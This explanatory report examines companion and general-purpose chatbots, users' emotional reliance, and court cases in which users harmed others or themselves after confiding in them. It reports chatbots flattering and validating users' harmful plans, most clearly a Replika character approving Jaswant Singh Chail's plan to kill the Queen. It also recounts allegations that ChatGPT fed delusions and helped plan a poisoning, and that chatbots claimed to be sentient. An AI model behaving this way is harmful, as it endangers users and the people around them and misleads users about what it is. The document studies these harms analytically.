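# Chatbot companionship, emotional reliance and harmful behaviour by users

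## What companion chatbots are and why people confide in them

Chatbots are computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Most users want information or help with work. A smaller number use chatbots for company and type things they have told nobody else. A few of those people have gone on to hurt themselves or somebody else, and police, lawyers and journalists have obtained logs of their earlier chats.

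When a person who confides in a chatbot does harm, the conversation may have contributed, or the person might have done the same after talking to nobody or using a search engine. Judging between these possibilities takes some knowledge of what the products are, who confides in them and how they produce a reply.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed by its makers, or set up by its user, to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. Michael Robb, in a presentation on teenagers and AI companions, describes Replika as a personal "friend" or "partner" that remembers conversations and lets the user adjust its appearance and personality. On Character.AI, users talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures, or make their own. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November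 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is designed for any task. Companion and general-purpose chatbots overlap more than their marketing suggests, because both run on the same technology and a user can ask a general-purpose chatbot to take on a name, a tone and a shared history. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on users who deliberately steer general-purpose assistants into relationships. Two of the most widely reported teenage suicides involved one chatbot of each kind: Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, used the companion chatbot Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who was 16, used ChatGPT (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*).

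### Who uses chatbots for company, and why

Few US adults use chatbots for companionship. In February 2026, 42% used them to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share who use chatbots for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

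The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University (2026) reported a much higher figure than Pew. It found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of those users consider the AI a friend. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) lists amusement and roleplay among the uses, alongside companionship in lonely moments. Pew's narrower wording is probably the better guide to how many people confide in a chatbot. Elon's survey is more useful for learning what they discuss with it, which includes health and lifestyle questions (67%), money (41%) and family issues (31%), according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*.

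Estimates for teenagers vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of middle and high school students use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

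Some of that difference may be real growth, since Pew's fieldwork is the oldest, but much of it is surely due to how the survey questions were worded. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a story from the US public broadcaster NPR, describes a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed. She would count towards the Jed Foundation's figure but perhaps not towards Pew's.

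A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries outside the United States found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In most of those countries, the most common rating of the relationship was middling. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a separate survey in which 77% of American teenagers had used chatbots or companions in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it "a lot".

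Lonelier people are more likely to confide in chatbots. Among children who use AI, Common Sense Media found that 45% of those who often or sometimes feel lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. A University of Bath study found that one in four students turned to chatbots for mental health help, and that those with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on them, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). These surveys can't establish whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in a story republished by OPB that preliminary data suggest both that children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may make their difficulties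 worse.

The most common reasons teenagers give for using companions are entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. Advice, constant availability and freedom from judgement come next. One teenager quoted there said, "real people are mean and judging and AI isn't." Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

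Privacy is part of the appeal. Some 19% of US adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and most of them do not tell their parents, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*. This secrecy is usually harmless, but if a user tells the chatbot that they want or plan to hurt themselves or someone else, no other person may learn of it unless the company monitors for such messages.

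### How a chatbot produces a reply

When the user sends a message, the software assembles one long text. It starts with the developer's instructions, which for a companion chatbot include a description of the character it plays. Any notes saved from earlier conversations come next, then the current conversation from its first line, and finally the new message. The software feeds this text into a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

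The model retains nothing between messages. It can follow a conversation because the software sends it the whole text again each time. To provide the "memory" that companies advertise, the software also saves short notes, such as that the user's sister is called Ana or that he sleeps badly, and adds the relevant ones to the text it sends later. A user who returns after two weeks to a question about Ana may well feel known.

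If a user has spent forty messages describing his manager as a liar, the model bases its next reply mostly on those messages. It has no one else's account of the manager, so a likely reply takes the lying for granted.

A chatbot's manner comes from its training. Developers first adjust the model's numbers on an enormous quantity of text, written in many tones, until it predicts the next word well. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, then compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a scoring formula, and they adjust the model again so that its replies score higher. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It favours patient, attentive and kind replies because people generally prefer them.

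It can also favour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user whatever the merits. People tend to like replies that take their side, and training can magnify even a slight preference. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two replies 55% of the time. Under the usual scoring formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Training to the theoretical optimum then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model may drift from its earlier version. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that used to produce either reply with equal probability now produces the flattering one 88% of the time.

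Real training is more complicated than this, and developers can tell raters to score flattery lower, so models differ a good deal in how much they flatter. But the explanation doesn't assume that the model wants to please users or that the company intends it to flatter them. Nguyen and colleagues cite related research suggesting that this kind of training can create incentives to shape what users believe.

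Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The team used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. Because they kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking, the figures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

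### Emotional reliance and overreliance

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort and help managing feelings. Nguyen and colleagues, whose definition this follows, do not regard it as harmful in itself, and there is some evidence of benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a chatbot than people on a waiting list. Because the comparison was with no treatment, the trial gives little evidence of how a chatbot compares with a therapist or a friend.

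Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. It is hard to tell when reliance reaches that point. When a doctor accepts a wrong answer from diagnostic software, it is clear afterwards that the doctor relied on it too much. Comfort can't be checked for correctness in this way, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for patterns in what users write, such as difficulty stopping, handing important judgements to the chatbot, or putting it ahead of the people in their lives.

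They applied this to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure roleplay. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, though in under 10% of the users' messages. Observable harm to the user or the user's relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. Most people who showed at least one of the behaviours therefore showed no visible harm, and a single instance is weak evidence of a problem. The logs may also leave out a lot. Among those with usable dates in the wider pool of donors, the median history spanned about a tenth of a day, too short to show a habit forming.

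### What a chatbot can contribute to a harmful act

In an invented case, a warehouse clerk believes he missed a promotion because his supervisor took credit for his work. After telling a chatbot about it every night for three weeks, he types that he wants to hurt the supervisor.

The chatbot might give the clerk facts by correctly answering a question that bears on what he has in mind. Or it might give him a plan by putting his half-formed ideas in order and filling the gaps. Both are facilitation, meaning practical help with a harmful act, and a chatbot can provide it in a neutral tone.

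Encouragement is a reply that approves of the intention or strengthens it, for instance by telling the clerk that the supervisor has it coming. It need not contain any useful facts. How the model produces replies directly affects the outcome here, because a model that tends to agree is responding to three weeks of the clerk's own account of his grievance.

The chatbot's last contribution is its failure to object. A friend who heard this might have told the clerk that he was being frightening, or phoned him the next morning, or phoned the supervisor. The chatbot offers sympathy and asks how work went that day. Even refusing his request would not be enough. The chatbot would have to discourage him, by arguing against the act or directing him to sources of help. If the clerk would otherwise have told nobody, the missing objection makes no difference, but if he would have told a friend, the chatbot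 replaced someone who might have stopped him.

People disagree about how much chatbots contribute to harm in real cases. Some people think a chatbot the user trusts can strengthen an intention to do harm. Some believe this happened with Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika companion that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II before police arrested him at Windsor Castle in 2021. Others think the chatbot supplied words and facts, and the user alone is responsible for what he did with them.

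## The view that a trusted chatbot can strengthen an intention to do harm

People who think chatbots contribute to violence disagree about how much. Valentina Pitardi, a researcher at the University of Surrey who has studied Replika, takes the more cautious position. In the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, she described AI friendship as a vicious circle because the chatbot "always reinforces what you're thinking". In her view, the chatbot strengthens bad feelings the user already has. Marjorie Wallace, who founded the mental health charity SANE, told the BBC that relying on AI friendships could have disturbing consequences for vulnerable people, such as those with depression or delusions.

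Jay Edelson, an American lawyer who represents bereaved families, goes much further. "AI is sending people on real-world missions which risk mass casualty events," he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). His client Joel Gavalas is suing Google over the death of his son Jonathan. Gavalas alleges that Jonathan came to believe that the chatbot Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", held in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and that he travelled to the area in tactical gear. If so, the chatbot may have given Jonathan the idea for the mission as well as encouraging him to carry it out.

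Lawyers who take this view usually blame the product's design. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the families, says GPT-4o was built to track past conversations, mirror users' emotions and respond with affection and flattery. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which was a version of ChatGPT. Memory and sycophancy are common in chatbots, so much of this description is plausible. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI wanted to prolong conversations, a claim about motive that needs evidence from inside the company.

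### How the influence would work

The accounts of families, lawyers and researchers suggest a sequence of six steps: disclosure, validation, a shared story, withdrawal from people who would object, rehearsal, and commitment. This sequence is a hypothesis, based mostly on the chat logs of people who had already come to harm or caused it. The view can be right about a person who skips some of the steps.

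Disclosure is the point at which the user tells the chatbot of a wish or plan to hurt someone. For the invented warehouse clerk, this is the night he types that he wants to hurt his supervisor. A chat log will show that he typed it and when. The view applies only if he was still undecided at that point, so an investigator would compare the date with his purchases, searches and diary. The investigator would also want to know whether he had told anyone else. If he had told his brother the same thing a month earlier, the brother's reaction would matter too.

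The chatbot then approves of the clerk or his plan. Approval is easy to find in a log, but its effect is much harder to establish, because a man whose resolve is growing anyway will also sound more resolute after each reply. An experimenter could test for the effect by randomly assigning people with a grudge to receive either agreeable or neutral replies, then measuring their anger. In a single case, the best sign that approval had an effect would be a hesitation that disappears straight after an approving reply.

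Over many evenings, a user and a chatbot may develop a shared story in which the harmful act makes sense. For example, a clerk calls his supervisor a thief, and the chatbot suggests that the theft is part of a campaign against the clerk. Later replies build on earlier ones, so the campaign tends to stay in the story. This explanation would be confirmed if an idea appeared first in the chatbot's messages and later in the user's own words elsewhere, such as in a letter or a police interview. If every idea appears first in the user's messages, the chatbot only elaborated on them.

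A user who withdraws from other people loses those who might have objected to his plans. Phone records and relatives' accounts could show whether the clerk saw less of his friends after he began confiding in the chatbot. The order matters a lot because lonely people are more likely to confide in chatbots, so he may have withdrawn first.

In rehearsal, the user goes over the act in conversation with the chatbot until it feels familiar. If this were strengthening the intention, the user's messages would become more specific, and real preparations would follow. Preparations made before the messages would suggest that the user was reporting a plan rather than forming one.

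A user has committed to the act once they treat it as settled, perhaps by setting a date or saying goodbye. The most persuasive evidence of the chatbot's influence would be a decision made soon after an exchange with it, together with the user's statement that the exchange made the difference. Even then, someone would have to judge what the user would have done without the exchange, which can't be determined from a chat log.

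### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making threats to kill and possessing an offensive weapon, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, with five more on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

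Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character that he named Sarai, the BBC reported. He joined Replika on 2 December, so they averaged more than 200 a day. He disclosed his intentions to Sarai, and it validated them. He asked whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, and it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this "very wise". He asked whether he had to try, and the chatbot told him that he did, according to Lee's (2023) live court report, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*.

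There are signs of the other steps as well. Chail told his family he was going to train with the Royal Marines, and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, the chatbot. He also wrote that he had told a horse in a field who he was and what he was planning. He could confide in either without being reported to the police, but only the chatbot replied. On 22 December he asked Sarai whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day. It is unclear whether he booked it before or after that exchange, but this is the closest the case comes to a decision that followed the chatbot's advice.

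Chail formed his plan before he started using the chatbot. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) dates the plan to early 2021, when Chail decided to avenge the 1919 massacre in the Indian city of Amritsar. That spring he applied for several military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the Royal Family. In September he searched online for the Queen's Christmas arrangements. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Parts of his journal may be unreliable, because he could have rewritten them to fit a story about himself. But even the much shorter planning period he gave a psychiatrist, two to three months, began before he started talking to Sarai.

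Gizmodo reported that the prosecution gave a different account, in which Chail had not decided to act on his thoughts until he shared them with Sarai. This might be consistent with the judge's dates, since a person can buy a weapon before deciding to use it. But it can't support the claim that the chatbot gave him the idea.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and two of them commented on the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail at Broadmoor, thought that his lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that the supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. They disagreed about almost everything else, including whether Chail had experienced a first episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality),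 which Brown diagnosed and Blackwood did not. Their agreement about the chatbot is therefore some evidence of its influence, although both worded their opinions tentatively and neither could observe what Chail would have done without it.

Hilliard recorded their opinions but made no finding of his own that the chatbot had strengthened the plan. He found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app, but that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". The illness had become attached to an existing preoccupation, and Chail's responsibility was still significant.

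The chatbot may have given Chail one new motive. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big part of why he went. On Christmas Eve, after he wrote that he would die the next day, Sarai agreed that they would be united in death. But Sarai had also discouraged him on 11 December, when he said that he would probably die carrying out his purpose and it replied that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told police that he had remembered this reply while hiding in the castle grounds and had given himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

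Chail's explanation is probably the best evidence in the case that the chatbot's words affected what he did, in this instance for the better. If it is true, there is reason to think that the approving messages could have affected him too. However, he gave it as a psychiatric patient under arrest, when he had an obvious interest in saying he had changed his mind.

Replika did not respond to the BBC's request for comment. In its terms and conditions, the company described its product as software to improve users' mood and emotional wellbeing, and said it was not a healthcare provider.

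### Stein-Erik Soelberg

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut (Fortune, 2025). The account of ChatGPT's role comes from Adams' estate, which sued OpenAI that December.

The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's paranoid delusions about his mother, told him that she was watching him, and taught him that he could trust nobody "except ChatGPT itself". The claims about his delusions describe a shared story, and the claim about trust describes withdrawal. The public chats, which are only part of the record, show no talk of killing his mother, and so no disclosure or rehearsal.

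Soelberg's case therefore requires a different version of the mechanism that might explain Chail's. Chail told Sarai about an intention he already had, whereas Soelberg, if the estate is right, got beliefs about his mother from ChatGPT that could lead him to form one. A chatbot could have this effect even if no message mentioned violence. The effect would be difficult to prove, because people with paranoid delusions attacked relatives long before chatbots existed. Proof would require evidence from the full log that ChatGPT introduced the suspicion of his mother or argued him out of doubts he still had.

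In another case, a woman accuses OpenAI of feeding her stalker's delusions. The company gave its general response to such claims, saying it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise signs of distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A second suit over the Greenwich killing accuses OpenAI of negligent design, Kang reported in *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide* (2026).

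### The suit by James Gates

James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's beliefs about him and then helped her plan to poison him. Unlike Adams, Gates is alive, but the headline of the Tom's Guide article *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts his case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting. Such totals can therefore include cases in which the alleged victim did not die.

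Very little about the alleged poisoning has been proved. Police charged Cheryl Gates, a school therapist, with attempted murder, contaminating food or drink, stalking and damage to property, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*. Her husband fell violently ill in July 2025 and later found a handwritten note, which he attributes to her. It listed substances, some marked "lethal", and reminders to clear conversations and log out of ChatGPT.

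Prosecutors dropped the attempted murder and contamination charges in April 2026. They could not prove an "overt act", and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical records, according to WJMX's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). She faces no pending criminal charges.

According to the complaint, Cheryl Gates first asked ChatGPT about work and the household, and gradually came to treat it as a confidant about her marriage. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing (quoted in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*). He alleges that it then produced a "personalized plan" (quoted in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). When she asked a question about a poison, ChatGPT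 reportedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

If the screenshots filed with the complaint are complete and accurate, that reply contains both encouragement and facilitation. The case would then be a better example of the mechanism than Soelberg's, because the log would cover the whole progression from grievance to plan. The interpretation is still one-sided, because James Gates, who calls his wife's fears delusions, is the person she was afraid of. A court would want evidence from someone else on whether they were delusions. Her lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

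OpenAI said that safety was a top priority and that it had banned the user and given information to the police. Chatbot makers facing similar suits have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. They have also argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech to which product liability law does not apply, the Daily Pioneer reported.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Families have alleged much the same mechanism in cases of self-harm. In their account, a teenager tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, receives sympathy or approval, and confides in it instead of in a parent who would have intervened.

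Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after long use of a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His family blames the company. Character.AI has since shown users a notice that everything its characters say is made up.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself. Their lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market for money, as Arshad reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025). OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the suit about safeguards it hoped to improve. It wrote that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).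 An order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit and the one from Adams' estate for joint handling.

Both boys confided in a chatbot and then died by suicide. Their families allege, but have not proved, that they would not have died without the chatbot. Even if proved, this would apply only partly to violence against others. Someone in despair can come to harm without believing anything false about another person, whereas the stories alleged in the Soelberg and Gates cases both depended on seeing someone else as an enemy.

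### The make-believe argument for company responsibility

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues, ethicists mostly based at Oxford, argue that if a chatbot strengthens a user's intention to do harm, its maker can't defend itself by saying that the user wrote half of the conversation and that nobody at the company meant any harm. They begin by asking why anyone would be moved by the words of something they know is a computer program.

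Voinea and colleagues base their explanation on the work of the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. A child who uses a cup as a stethoscope knows that it is a cup, but the players use it to guide what they imagine. Readers use a novel in the same way, and can weep over a character without believing that he exists. Voinea and colleagues apply this idea to a chatbot's text, except that the user and the chatbot make up the story together. They quote a woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend. She said she did not believe that he was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real".

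Novels can do harm too. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself, in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Voinea and colleagues would not normally blame a novelist for this. They apply a minimal duty of care, which holds people responsible for harm their creation contributes to if a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen it and could have taken steps to reduce the risk. Goethe had little way to reduce the risk once the book was sold, because he could not watch his readers or alter their copies.

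Makers of online games have more control over what happens after release, because they can track how people play and change the rules. Chatbot companies have even more, because they can monitor individual conversations as they happen and update the chatbot for everybody. Replika's maker released such an update to reduce erotic roleplay after its chatbots had sexually harassed users.

A remaining objection is that users steer the story themselves. Voinea and colleagues answer that the story is "leaky" fiction, because companies make it harder for users to keep it separate from their lives. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and a last page, a companion chatbot is available all day in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations, and may tell the user that it missed them. Voinea and colleagues argue that a company that profits from users' confusion can't use it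 as a defence.

The Chail case supports the part of the argument about control. Chail typed his purpose in plain words eight days before he entered the castle grounds, and even a crude filter could have caught it. Replika's maker only had to foresee that one of its many lonely users might announce a plan to kill someone and receive an agreeable reply. The argument is harder to apply to Soelberg's case because he made no explicit threat. OpenAI would have had to recognise a delusion from its context, and Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring software often misses context.

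Lawsuits against OpenAI make more specific allegations about what it knew and could have done. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed together in November 2025 allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, said "OpenAI knew this would happen", and that the company denies wrongdoing. Internal documents could settle much of this. If the warnings existed, OpenAI would find it very hard to call the general risk unforeseeable.

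The make-believe part of the argument is less convincing for the users who seem most at risk. On 18 December Chail suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard thought that Chail tested reality in this way but did not accept the results. A man who believes that an angel is speaking to him is no longer playing make-believe, and a notice that everything is made up probably would not have helped him much. The theory also explains little about the plan alleged in the Gates suit, where the danger came from facts about real substances. In both cases the argument has to rely on foreseeability and control, which would matter just as much if chatbots had nothing to do with fiction.

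Voinea and colleagues distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability, and they ask companies to take reasonable steps, since no medium can eliminate harm. They add that if grave harms kept recurring despite serious efforts, the most responsible choice might be to withdraw the chatbot. Making that choice would mean weighing the harms against the comfort that other users get, and a handful of court cases are too little evidence to compare the two.

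They also assume that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Replika's maker could have been careless in December 2021 even if Chail, who already owned the crossbow, would have gone to Windsor without ever talking to Sarai. In that case, the company would deserve blame for its carelessness but not for the attempt on the Queen's life.

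## The view that responsibility stays with the user

OpenAI stated this view plainly after a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general says that Phoenix Ikner, who faces murder charges over the shooting, consulted ChatGPT beforehand. "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime," the company's spokeswoman wrote, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). She added that ChatGPT had given factual answers and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (2026). In court, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

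Some writers with no stake in the company agree. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, argues that a curious or frightened person could have asked any of Ikner's questions, and that even together they might not have looked like a plan, because he also talked to ChatGPT about homework, exercise, girls and being bullied. According to the lawsuit Brown criticises, ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline.

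People who hold this view think that the user formed the intention, chose what to type and carried out the act, and that an earlier conversation is poor evidence that the chatbot had any part in it. They may still accept that chatbots can cause harm.

### People in crisis seek out chatbots

People who are already in trouble may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. If so, many of those who later hurt somebody would have talked to one first, even if the conversations had no effect on them. Researchers call this selection, and there is good evidence of it. In the US survey behind *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 28% of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician. Some of these patients may just be more willing to ask anyone for help, but a doctor's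 patients are still more likely than other people to be unwell.

Other surveys fit this pattern, though they included only people who already used chatbots for support. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, about 82% of participants from the general public were in psychological treatment or had been in the past. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns, whose most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also found a fear of burdening others among 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. Chatbots did not create this fear in people who already had it before using one.

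Several users in the suicide lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot, and Adam Raine had reportedly sought help elsewhere first, according to Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*. Jaswant Singh Chail bought his crossbow before he joined Replika.

Selection explains why a troubled person starts talking to a chatbot, but it explains little of what happens to him over the following month. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Some first use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep and withdraw from other people. The illness might have followed the same course without a chatbot, and clinicians who meet these patients late cannot check whether it would have.

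Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported similar benefits to other participants, but more reliance and more chatbot behaviour that facilitated harm. Both sides can use this finding. Selection could explain the difference, because people who are thinking about suicide bring it up more often and so give the chatbot more chances to reply badly. But critics fear exactly these replies to vulnerable people, and a bad reply is no less bad because the person was already vulnerable. To separate selection from influence, researchers would have to assess people before their first chatbot conversation, then follow them alongside similar people who never start using one.

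### How many offenders would have used a chatbot anyway

By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than a billion people now use AI. In any group that large, some people will commit murder or kill themselves, whatever their chatbots write. Ajmani and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

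Some violent attackers will have confided in a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on violence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country commit a serious violent attack each year, that 40% of adults use chatbots, and that 10% confide in one. If chatbots have no effect and attackers are like everybody else, 400 of the attackers will have used a chatbot and 100 will have confided in one. If attackers are instead lonelier than average, and therefore twice as likely to confide, 200 will have confided in one. Journalists could then report almost four such cases a week even though chatbots had caused none of the attacks.

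A list of cases is therefore weak evidence, however long it gets. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who resemble the attackers in age, sex, mental health, history of violence and access to weapons, but who did not attack anyone. If 20% of both groups had confided in a chatbot, there would be no sign of an effect. If the figure were 30% among the attackers and 20% in the comparison group, the odds of having confided would be about 1.7 times as high among the attackers. Even this difference might only mean that people who are close to committing an attack have more to confide.

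A more useful comparison would be among people who had told a chatbot about a plan to cause harm. Researchers could check whether those whose chatbot approved acted on the plan more often than those whose chatbot objected. They would need chat logs from the companies and crime records from the police, and linking the two would raise serious privacy problems.

Base rates also offer only limited reassurance. In the invented country, the number of attacks would commonly vary by about 30 from one year to the next by chance alone (the square root of 1,000 is about 32), so nobody would notice ten extra attacks a year caused by chatbots in the national figures. A base rate also can't settle an individual case in which investigators have the chat log. It gives a reason to expect that many attackers will have used chatbots, but not that a chatbot will have told one of them to go ahead.

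### Songs, films and video games

Families blamed entertainment for deaths long before chatbots existed. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* lists suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song in 1985, supposed subliminal messages in Judas Priest's music in 1990, the online game *EverQuest* in 2002 and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* in 2021. Such suits generally failed, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the families could not show that the work had caused the death. An essay in The Philosophical Salon gives another example of blaming entertainment, the 1980s fear that the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* promoted Satanism. The media scholar Kirsten Drotner calls such episodes media panics.

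Researchers have studied violent video games in more depth than most of these. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign volunteers to play a violent or a non-violent game, then measure some mild form of aggression a few minutes later. Random assignment avoids selection bias, but no ethical experiment can measure murder. Researchers can ask about real fights in surveys, but those results are open to selection bias because aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that there was too little evidence to blame violent games for violence, although it found a small link with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

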